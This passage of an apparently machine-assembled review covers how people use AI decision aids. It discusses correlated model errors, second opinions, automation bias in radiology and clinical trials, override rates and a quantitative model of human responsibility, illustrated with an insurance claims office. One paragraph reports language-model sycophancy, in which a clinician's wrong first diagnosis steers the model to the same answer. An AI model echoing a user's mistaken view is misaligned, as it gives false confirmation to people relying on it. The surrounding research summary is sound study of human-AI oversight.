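Agreement between two sources is stronger evidence when their errors are independent than when they make the same errors. Suppose two assessments of a yes-or-no question are each right 75% of the time, whichever answer is true, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent, both are right in 56.25% of cases and both are wrong in 6.25%, so they agree in 62.5% of cases and are right in 90% of those (56.25/62.5). If they always make the same errors, they agree every time and are right 75% of the time, so the second assessment adds nothing.

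Most pairs of sources fall somewhere between these extremes. If *r* is the correlation between their errors, the chance that a shared answer is right is

(0.5625 + 0.1875*r*) / (0.625 + 0.375*r*)

| Correlation between errors | How often the two agree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 70% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 81% |
| 0.8 | 92.5% | 77% |
| 1 | 100% | 75% |

When two sources make similar errors, they agree more often and their agreement is less informative. Disagreement is still as informative when it occurs, because exactly one of the two must then be right, which lowers each one's chance of being right from 75% to 50%. A reviewer using such an aid should therefore pay more attention to conflict than to agreement, the opposite of what the car buyers did.

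The result also depends on the even starting odds. If one claim in ten deserves refusal, two independent assessments that both recommend "refuse" are right only half the time.

AI systems share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models on HELM, a collection of language-model tests. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and slightly more often if they came from the same company. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so two strong advisers may be less independent than two weak ones.

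*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters. Some of that correlation may come from the events, since a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong. But the human forecasters faced surprises too, and their errors were much less correlated.

A majority vote among language models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select it.

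The two assessments in the car experiment came from the same model, so they probably had more in common than assessments from two companies' models would. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which people counted sources that relied on one another as separate support for a claim, despite instructions not to. An on-screen warning may therefore not be enough to prevent this mistake.

A reviewer can also create false agreement. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes how a clinician's wrong first diagnosis can steer a model towards the same answer, which then appears to confirm the diagnosis. A claims reviewer who types "this looks like an old leak, doesn't it?" runs the same risk. The paper suggests asking the model a neutral question and recording both opinions before either side sees the other's, but presents both safeguards as ideas to test.

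The insurer can check old claims with known answers to find out how often its own aid is wrong when the modalities agree and when they conflict. Suppose they agreed on 880 of 1,000 claims and conflicted on the other 120, and the aid got 26 of the first group and 24 of the second wrong. The chance of error is then about 3% after agreement and 20% after a conflict. Even 20% is below the threshold for overriding "pay", but it makes further reading much more valuable. The document that had an 80% chance of exposing an error was worth 3.6 when the chance of error was 5%. It is worth 14.4 after a conflict and only about 2.1 after agreement, barely more than the 2 it costs to read.

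### Second opinions and panels of advisers

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) studied second opinions and found almost the opposite of the car experiment, where agreement changed people's decisions and disagreement did not. People judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right on 15. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some also saw another online worker's judgement. People followed the AI less when this worker disagreed with it, whether the AI was right or wrong, but when the worker agreed, they followed it no more than they would have without a second opinion.

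Second opinions reduced the number of wrong recommendations people followed but increased the number of right ones they rejected. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. People took longer when the worker giving the second opinion often disagreed with the AI, so the office would spend more time without getting better decisions.

Poor second opinions may be part of the reason. Lu and colleagues chose workers who agreed with the AI on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews. A worker who agreed on 30%, or six of the 20 reviews, could be right on at most 11, which are those six and the five that the AI got wrong. Such a worker's disagreement was usually a bad reason to doubt the AI, though an experienced colleague's might be a much better one.

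In a second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI. This label made little difference. Accuracy fell significantly in two of the four groups that received second opinions. The opinions labelled as AI were the same workers' judgements, so the experiment tested how people respond to the label, not how useful a real second AI would be.

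In a third experiment, people could press a button to request a second opinion. Those who used it followed fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting more right ones, but only when the available opinions mostly agreed with the AI. People chose whether to press the button, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of randomly assigned groups.

The results may differ from those of the car experiment because people count how many sources support each answer. When a second opinion disagrees with the AI, each answer has one source behind it. When a car's photographs and specifications conflict on a yes-or-no question, the fused advice must agree with one of them, so the screen shows two sources for that answer and one against it. People may take this to mean that the system has already settled the conflict. Neither study tested this explanation.

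Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied such majorities in *More Isn't Always Better*. In their main experiment, 260 people in Japan predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They gave a first answer, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then answered again. Each adviser was right on exactly 70% of cases, but not always the same ones.

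Three advisers produced better decisions than one on two of the tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. If the advisers' errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. These advisers had all learned from the same 500 training cases, so adding advisers would have improved accuracy by less than that.

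Unanimity had a strong effect on people who had started with a different answer:

| Task | Panel of three | Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | Kept a right answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 21% |
| Income | Split two to one | 46% | 60% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 42% |
| Reoffending | Split two to one | 31% | 75% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 32% |
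| Dating | Split two to one | 37% | 65% |

A single dissenter made people much more likely to keep a right answer, but also less likely to accept a correction. With five advisers, people's accuracy improved after a four-to-one split, but not after a three-to-two split. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion, although a near-even split also gives people little information to use.

The table exaggerates the effect of unanimity itself, because the researchers did not assign unanimity at random. Advisers tend to agree on easier cases, and in the panels of five their unanimous advice was highly accurate, so people had good reason to give it more weight. The car experiment avoided this problem by holding accuracy constant and still found that agreement made people follow wrong advice more often.

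### When the aid is unsure

An aid that could flag its likely errors could send those cases to a person. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether people help on such cases. They used questions on general knowledge, science, long texts and deception. GPT-5-mini, a small language model, answered each question 20 times and reported its confidence. For the final test, they kept 122 of the questions on which the model was least confident.

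People working alone were right on 28.4% of these questions, and the model was right on 37.7%. When people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, they were right on 38.3%, which is better than the model by less than one question in 122.

With this help, people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right (p = 0.006). On questions it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance (p = 0.213). About two-thirds of the total gain came from people adopting the model's right answers. The study was small, and the fact that only one result was significant does not prove that the two effects differ. But the study gives no good evidence that people caught the model's errors, even on questions selected because the model was unsure.

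Xu and colleagues found that people shown two suggested answers anchored on the first and discounted the second. The second could have helped them catch errors, since it was sometimes right when the first was wrong. On tedious questions, people also used a suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it.

The model's confidence was a poor guide to its errors. Across 952 test questions, choosing between the model's answer and the people's answer according to confidence gave 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence was too similar on right and wrong answers to identify them. On the deception tasks, where the question was whether another AI or a person was being dishonest, confidence predicted errors no better than chance. All the participants were online workers without specialist training,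 so experts might have been right on many more of the questions the model got wrong.

Xu and colleagues also split each question into parts and asked people about the parts the model was least confident in. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but lowered it by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. These figures are rough because the eight collections of test questions supplied only about 15 questions each on average. The method made no difference on the deception tasks, because the model split up the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none of the parts addressed whether the speaker was being deceptive.

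Another approach is for the aid to give a recommendation only when its confidence is high. *Just how sure are you?* recommends this for clinicians, who would then have fewer suggestions to verify. But a reviewer may take the absence of a recommendation as a sign that nothing is wrong, as Skitka's students did when their aid failed to announce an event. The screen should therefore show that the aid has no recommendation. The insurer should also check that the aid would often be wrong on the claims for which it gives none.

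### Professionals with multimodal aids

Participants in all these experiments were members of the public. Research on professionals comes mostly from medicine and seldom addresses the same question. *Do Multimodal Vision-Language Models Enhance the Medical Diagnostic Process?* (Eauchai, Otálora González and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of models that read both images and text, and found that physicians with these aids diagnosed more accurately than those without them. This is encouraging, but average accuracy can rise while people catch fewer errors, as the car experiment showed.

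Some research on professionals leaves out the images. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025) examined how eye specialists worked with AMIE, a diagnostic AI, using written descriptions of patients and their scans. The descriptions already stated what the scans showed, so the specialists had no chance to catch the AI misreading a scan.

Experiments that deliberately give professionals wrong advice cover only a few fields. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* lists mammography, chest radiography and pathology, and reports that no comparable experiment has tested sonographers while they perform ultrasound scans. Sonographers choose which images the AI tool receives, so a wrong first impression could affect both their own judgement and the images on which the tool bases its advice.

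Clinicians seem to want the separate assessments. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which clinicians accepted an AI's findings from an image more readily than its overall synthesis, because they preferred evidence they could weigh themselves. Professionals may also make better use of conflicting assessments, since a radiologist knows when to trust a scan over a patient's history. The car experiment offers only weak evidence on this. Participants who knew more about car prices overrode more of the wrong advice but were no more accurate overall, which suggests that they also overrode more of the right advice.

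Even a good trial of professionals could test them on the wrong patients. Li and Wang warn that researchers who include only patients with complete test results may exclude the low-risk nodules for which avoiding a biopsy matters most. An insurer that tested its aid only on claims with photographs, letters and a full history would likewise miss the many routine claims that arrive with only a form and one blurred picture.

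## How often people miss errors and how often they override good advice

An insurer that has tested its reviewers with seeded errors can compare their results with those of published experiments. In these experiments, the share of wrong recommendations that misled people ranges from about one in twelve to four in five. The studies differ in who took part, how often the aid was wrong and what counted as a miss, so each rate needs to be read alongside the study's design.

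### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

The best-known figures come from *Automation bias in mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

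Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating to 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

These differences overstate the harm done by wrong advice, because the experiment compared wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. If the very experienced radiologists would have rated 65% of the mammograms correctly without advice, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 17 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 20. The inexperienced group's 80% error rate is an upper limit on how often they adopted a wrong suggestion, because some of their wrong ratings may have differed from the one the system suggested.

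### Radiographers who answered before seeing the advice

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) later found a much smaller effect in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. They recruited 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers and gave each person three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand, drawn at random from a set of 21. Participants judged whether each image showed an abnormality, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally the AI's verdict with its confidence. The AI had performed well on images from the collection used to develop it, but it was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations.

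| Participants | AI right: before advice | AI right: after | AI wrong: before advice | AI wrong: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49.2% | 62.6% | 62.3% | 57.5% |
| Students | 44.3% | 57.3% | 59.0% | 49.4% |
| Qualified | 50.5% | 65.2% | 68.6% | 64.3% |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall, 9.6 among students and 4.3 among qualified radiographers. None of these losses is firmly established. Rainey and colleagues report the change with right advice as statistically significant, but not the change with wrong advice, and the students' loss amounts to about five answers out of 53.

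The before and after figures also aren't directly comparable, because the first answers were about single images and the last were about a whole examination, after participants had seen every view. Extra views should help people whatever the AI says, so the table may understate the harm from wrong verdicts and overstate the benefit from right ones. The researchers asked for a judgement of the whole examination just before revealing the AI's verdict, which would have been a better baseline, but they left those answers out of the analysis.

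The effect was much smaller than in mammography, and differences in experience can't explain why. Student radiographers lost 9.6 points, while even the very experienced radiologists in mammography did 36.8 points worse with wrong suggestions than with right ones.

Part of the gap arises because the studies make different comparisons. In the radiography study, right advice added 13.4 points and wrong advice took away 4.8, a difference of 18.2 points. That difference is the closest equivalent to the mammography figures, and it is about half the smallest of them.

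Answering first may explain some of the remaining difference, since it gave the radiographers an opinion to defend. But the tasks also differed. The radiologists chose among BI-RADS categories, which have no sharp boundaries, so a suggestion could easily move a rating by one step, whereas the radiographers answered a yes-or-no question. The radiologists had also just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, while the radiographers' AI was wrong on 43% of examinations and their average trust in it fell by 0.7 on a five-point scale during the study. Neither experiment isolated any of these factors, so the order of advice is only a plausible explanation.

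Recording people's first answers shows who changed their mind after seeing the AI's output, but not whether they were right to rely on it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents rated mammograms, saw an AI's output and explained any changes. Some changed their rating because they noticed a finding they had overlooked, and a similar number because they trusted the AI more than themselves. Likewise, a reviewer who changes a decision after rereading the plumber's report is doing something different from one who changes it because the screen shows "pay".

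### Wrong advice compared with no advice

Three studies measured what people did without an AI, which gives a better estimate of the harm. The first, on errors of omission, is by Taib and colleagues (2026), whose work Sánchez reviews. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. The researchers deliberately chose a set with many AI errors. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

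The second study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, used false alarms. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, with and without AI, looking for bulges in the arteries. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable without the AI and 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

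The third study was much larger. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes how Jabbour and colleagues gave 572 hospital clinicians in 13 US states nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays and laboratory results. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were in each case, and had no AI help with the first two cases. According to McKnight's Senior Living, their accuracy was 73.0% without AI. It rose by 2.9 percentage points with a standard AI model and fell by 11.3 points with a systematically biased one.

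At those rates, clinicians would do worse with an aid than alone if it behaved like the biased model on more than about one case in five. Their performance fell much less than the screening readers' did, perhaps because symptoms and laboratory results gave them evidence against the AI, while a reader who overlooks a faint tumour has nothing else to prompt a second look. However, the two studies scored performance differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

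### Physicians with a language model

Language models can give a complete diagnosis and explain it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested whether doctors who had studied the weaknesses of such models would still follow the models' mistakes. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

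Half the physicians, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received them with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2026. According to its preprint, physicians' reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the partly wrong ones, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points. Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the partly wrong ones, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

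These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did not affect how physicians handled the other three, the average loss on the flawed cases was about twice as large, or 28 points of reasoning score and 37 points of diagnostic accuracy. But if physicians who noticed an error then trusted ChatGPT less, some of the loss may have come from later cases where its advice was right.

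Like the mammography experiment, the trial compared right advice with wrong advice, because every physician had access to the model. Every physician had also taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. But the effect was large even after 20 hours of instruction, and the same team has since tried to reduce it in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026).

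### Military cadets and the public

The lowest published rates come from an aircraft-recognition task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, of similar age, who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw advice that the researchers attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

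On the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and members of the public in 9.0%. Judging by the number of trials, these percentages probably include rounds with correct advice, where this mistake was impossible. On rounds with wrong advice, the adjusted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

Those rates count only people who gave up a right answer, because anyone whose first answer already matched the wrong advice had nothing to switch. Many first answers were probably wrong. In practice rounds without time pressure, cadets classified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is hardly better than guessing. If first answers in the test were equally accurate, cadets abandoned about 11% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and the public about 35%.

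People who can barely do a task have good reason to take advice, so some of the public's switching may have been sensible. But adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference between the groups. Cadets also switched more often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively (8.5% of trials) than when it was supposedly still being tested (4.6%), while the public barely distinguished between the two.

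Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' results. The comparison can't establish this, because the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took it in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. The cadets were also mostly men, better at the task and all at one institution.

### The rates side by side

The table shows how often people were wrong on the cases where the aid was wrong, for the studies that report this separately.

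| Study | People | Wrong without advice | Wrong with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced radiologists | Not measured | 80% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced radiologists | Not measured | 55% |
| Taib and colleagues | Breast-screening readers | 29% | 61% |
| Aneurysm study | Inexperienced readers | 37% | 77% |
| Aneurysm study | Very experienced readers | 37% | 37% |
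| Rainey and colleagues | Student radiographers | 41% | 51% |
| Rainey and colleagues | Qualified radiographers | 31% | 36% |

For the aneurysm study, any rating other than "unremarkable" counts as wrong. If the rates in the last column applied to the claims office, it would miss between 18 and 40 errors out of 50, which is too wide a range for planning.

If an insurer's reviewers miss 37% of seeded errors, the aid may therefore be causing many of those misses or none of them. The very experienced aneurysm readers had the same error rate with and without the AI, so they were misreading difficult scans rather than following bad advice. The insurer can find out whether its aid is causing misses only by having other reviewers decide the same claims without it.

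Definitions of a miss also vary. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a study of breast imaging, counted automation bias whenever a resident's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion. That includes mistakes the resident would have made without the AI, a kind of mistake the West Point study excludes. The same reviewers would therefore have a higher miss rate under the breast imaging study's definition.

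### How often people override right advice

In a yes-or-no task, anyone who answers wrongly after correct advice has overridden it. By that measure, participants in the radiography study overrode 37% of the AI's correct verdicts and 57.5% of its wrong ones. Students hardly distinguished between the two, overriding 43% of correct verdicts and 49% of wrong ones (a *d*′ of about 0.2). Qualified radiographers distinguished them better, overriding 35% of correct verdicts and 64% of wrong ones (a *d*′ of about 0.8). Some of this apparent skill comes from the choice of cases, because the examinations that the AI got wrong were easier for participants even before they saw its advice.

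*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 had little effect on physicians' diagnostic scores. Half of the fifty physicians in the trial had access to the model while they worked through difficult written cases. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the physicians without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians may have dismissed good suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or they may have asked the model poor questions. The trial did not test either explanation, so it can't be used to estimate how often physicians wrongly override good advice.

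*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to an explanation by comparing radiologists' judgements with those of an ideal reader, who combines an AI's prediction with other evidence according to the laws of probability. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same image, and so counted the same evidence twice. When the radiologist and the AI agree, the first mistake makes the radiologist less sure than the evidence warrants, while the second makes the radiologist too sure.

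In a study of real bail decisions, Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. An average over all the judges would hide that minority, and a ban on overrides would prevent their useful corrections as well as the other judges' mistakes.

Some professionals catch faulty scores on the job. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who decide which calls to a US child-welfare hotline to investigate. The staff saw a computer-generated risk score, but a technical fault caused the system to miscalculate some scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. They also had the caller's account, so they could notice when the score didn't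 fit it.

The West Point study also reports "algorithm aversion" in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public. This rate appears to include every round in which the AI was right and the person kept their first answer, even when that answer was also right. A benchmark for needless overrides has to exclude the rounds in which both were right.

A high override rate may also be justified. Sánchez cites an independent evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system used in hundreds of US hospitals, in which only 12% of alerts were correct. A doctor who dismissed seven out of eight alerts could have been right every time. The model also missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Counting overrides would not reveal those errors, because the model gave no alert to override.

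### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The second difference was 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. The losses occurred mainly in decision tasks, while results were more promising in tasks that involved creating content. The combination tended to do better than either people or AI alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

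In yes-or-no decisions, a person who follows every recommendation is exactly as accurate as the aid. Overriding wrong advice adds a correct decision, and overriding right advice removes one. If people with an aid are less accurate than the aid alone, they must have overridden right advice more often than wrong advice, as participants in the used-car experiment did.

The meta-analysis therefore shows that overriding advice can hurt performance, but it can't rule out automation bias in the same experiments. The car buyers also followed most of the wrong advice they received. A reviewer who approved every recommendation unread would match the aid's accuracy, and so would score higher on this measure than the average combination in the 106 experiments.

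### What raises and lowers the rates

In all three imaging studies that compared levels of experience, wrong advice had less effect on more experienced people. Only the small aneurysm study found no effect among experts. Experience seems to help because it gives people sound judgement of their own to compare with the advice, and the difference in *d*′ between students and qualified radiographers fits this explanation. General knowledge of AI is a different kind of expertise, and Qazi's physicians had some of it. In the West Point study, people's knowledge of, experience with and familiarity with AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice, once the analysis controlled for their group.

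People may defer to advice about equally whether it comes from an AI or a human. Sánchez cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021) in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' diagnoses to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Cadets changed their answers about equally often after advice from an AI (6.5%) and from a human analyst (6.1%). Much of what these experiments measure is therefore ordinary deference to advice, which an insurer would not remove by replacing the AI with a senior colleague.

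The kind of task probably matters a great deal. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients that Sánchez reviews, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 54.8% of patients when software marked possible growths on the screen, compared with 40.4% without it. A doctor can check such a mark by looking at it, but checking a language model's diagnosis takes much of the reasoning needed to reach one on one's own. This may be why GPT-4 helped Goh's physicians so little. Sánchez presents this contrast as an untested hypothesis, but it is consistent with the maze experiments, in which explanations helped when they made answers easier to check.

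People also seem to miss more errors when errors are rare. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite Lyell and Coiera's conclusion that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Most of the experiments above used aids that were wrong far more often than people would accept at work. For example, the mammography suggestions were wrong in 30% of the test cases, and the radiography AI was wrong in 43%.

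### Why laboratory rates do not transfer directly

An insurer that applies these miss rates to an aid that is wrong on only 5% of claims may underestimate the share of errors people will miss, because people start looking for errors when they encounter them frequently.

The stakes were also lower, because nobody's treatment depended on the mammography ratings. Real consequences might make people more careful, though the evidence on higher stakes described earlier gives little reason to expect this. Almost half the radiography participants looked at the X-rays on a mobile phone, and only 3% used a proper diagnostic workstation. Poor viewing conditions would make people less sure of their own judgement and could increase their reliance on the AI.

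Results from actual screening show that an aid can be useful despite a high miss rate. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or standard reading by two radiologists. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. Sánchez reports that AI-supported screening also detected 80.5% of all the cancers that came to light before the next screening round, compared with 73.8% for standard reading.

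These results are consistent with the laboratory studies. Suppose an AI misses 10% of cancers and, as in Taib's experiment, readers find 39% of those instead of 71%. That lowers detection across all cancers by 3.2 percentage points. Screening still improves overall if the AI's prompts raise detection of the other 90% by more than 3.6 points. But the women whose cancers the AI missed would be worse off than without it, and trial results that count only total cancers cannot show how many of these women there were.

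## How much responsibility the person has, feels and is given

When a manager and a reviewer disagree about who is to blame for a mistaken payment, such as the one for the kitchen floor, the insurer has to distinguish between how much the reviewer's judgement influenced the outcome, how responsible the reviewer feels, and how much other people blame the reviewer.

Responsibility calibration is how well the responsibility a person feels or is given matches their actual influence on the outcome. It is poor when a reviewer who decides most claims alone feels little responsibility for them, or when a manager fully blames a reviewer who had no way of catching the error. The term is not well established. Researchers more often write about *causal responsibility*, a person's actual contribution to an outcome, and about a *responsibility gap* when nobody can say how to divide responsibility between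 person and machine.

Reviewers may also miss errors when their sense of responsibility is poorly calibrated. A reviewer who thinks the aid carries the responsibility has less reason to open the plumber's report, and one who expects blame for any bad outcome may choose the decision that is easiest to defend.

### A person's share of the decision

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) measures a person's influence by how poorly an observer could predict the person's decisions from the aid's output alone. The score is 0 if the output predicts every decision perfectly, because the person has then added nothing, and 1 if it doesn't help predict the decisions at all.

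The model measures uncertainty as *entropy*, a quantity from information theory. A decision that could equally well go either way has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that is certain in advance has an entropy of 0. For a decision *X* with possible values *x*, the formula is

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

The *conditional entropy* *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains about *X* when the observer already knows *Y*. To find it, one calculates the entropy of *X* separately for each value of *Y* and takes the average, weighted by how often each value occurs. With *X* as the person's decision and *Y* as the aid's recommendation, the person's responsibility is

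Resp = *H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*) = [*H*(*X*,*Y*) − *H*(*Y*)] / *H*(*X*)

where *H*(*X*,*Y*) is the entropy of the two together. This version applies to an aid that only recommends. In the general version, the system's final action replaces *X*, and everything the machine senses, infers and selects replaces *Y*, so the model also covers machines that can act by themselves.

Suppose the claims aid recommends "pay" on half the claims and "refuse" on the other half, and a reviewer agrees with 90% of each. The calculation takes three steps:

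1. The reviewer also pays half the claims, so *H*(*X*) is 1 bit.
2. An observer who sees the recommendation has a 90% chance of guessing the decision. The remaining uncertainty is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or 0.47 bits.
3. Dividing 0.47 by 1 gives a responsibility of 0.47.

| Agreement with the aid | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
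| 100% | 0 |

A reviewer who overrides only one recommendation in ten still scores nearly 0.5, because no one can predict from the recommendations alone which ones the reviewer will override.

Douer and Meyer also calculated the share of responsibility a perfectly rational person would have. In their example, a weapon system classifies objects as targets and a human operator decides whether to attack. If the system's ability to tell targets from other objects (*d*′) is more than twice the operator's, the operator's share falls below 20%, and at more than three times it is close to zero. When the two are equally able, the operator's share is 40–60% if both are good and 60–80% if both are poor, since a poor aid adds little to the operator's own judgement.

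The operator's share of responsibility also grows when the operator and the designer disagree about which mistakes are worse. A rational operator then relies less on the machine, even if it is better than the operator at telling cases apart. In one comparison, with a machine three times as good as the operator, the share rose from under 10% to 40–50% when their thresholds for attacking differed by a factor of more than ten.

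The result was the same whether the operator had to approve each attack or could only stop it, although the model does not include the operator's reaction time. Douer and Meyer conclude that rules requiring a "human in the loop" do not guarantee that the human has any real influence.

### Problems with using the score on real decisions

An insurer could calculate this score from its decision log, but could easily misread it, because the score doesn't measure whether overrides are right. Two of the imaginary reviewers from earlier each overrode 40 of 1,000 recommendations, one on good grounds and the other at random. Both score about 0.24 if recommendations and overrides divide evenly between "pay" and "refuse". A reviewer who tossed a coin for every claim would score 1.

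A low score also doesn't prove that the aid influenced the reviewer. A reviewer who never looked at the screen and judged every claim correctly would agree with a 95% accurate aid 95% of the time and would score 0.29, even though every decision came from their own judgement. The score measures only the unique part of that judgement, which the aid could not have supplied.

The score also depends on the mix of claims. If the aid recommends "pay" on 90% of claims and the reviewer still agrees with 90% of each kind of recommendation, the score rises from 0.47 to 0.69. If the aid recommends "pay" on every claim, its recommendations can't help an observer predict which ones the reviewer will override, so a reviewer who overrides even one scores 1. Scores are therefore hard to compare between offices with different mixes of claims.

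Finally, the score assumes that the person, the aid and the cases stay much the same over time. It is an average over many decisions, so it does not apply to a single payment. For single events, Douer and Meyer describe an older model in which a person's responsibility is 1/(*N* + 1). Here *N* is the smallest number of changes to the situation, mainly to what other people did, that would have made the person's action decisive. The reviewer, acting alone, could have stopped the kitchen-floor payment, so *N* is 0 and responsibility is 1. If a colleague had also approved the claim and either approval was enough to release the money, *N* would be 1 and responsibility would be one half.

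A reviewer who approves everything therefore has an average share of responsibility of 0, but full responsibility for the kitchen-floor payment. Both figures are correct because the first measures how much the reviewer adds to the aid over a year, and the second is based on what would have happened if the reviewer had refused that one claim.

### Predicted, measured and felt contributions

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether people behave as the model predicts. Sixty students played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be longer. The lengths of defective and intact items overlapped a lot for half the students (a discrimination level, *d*′, of 1) and only a little for the other half (*d*′ of 2.3). An aid showed a red or green signal before the student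 accepted or rejected the item. Every student worked with both a weak aid (*d*′ of 1) and a strong one (*d*′ of 2.3).

Afterwards the students rated, from 1 to 7, how much they had used the aid and whether they could have done as well without it. The researchers combined the answers into a score for felt contribution.

| Student | Aid | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
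|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
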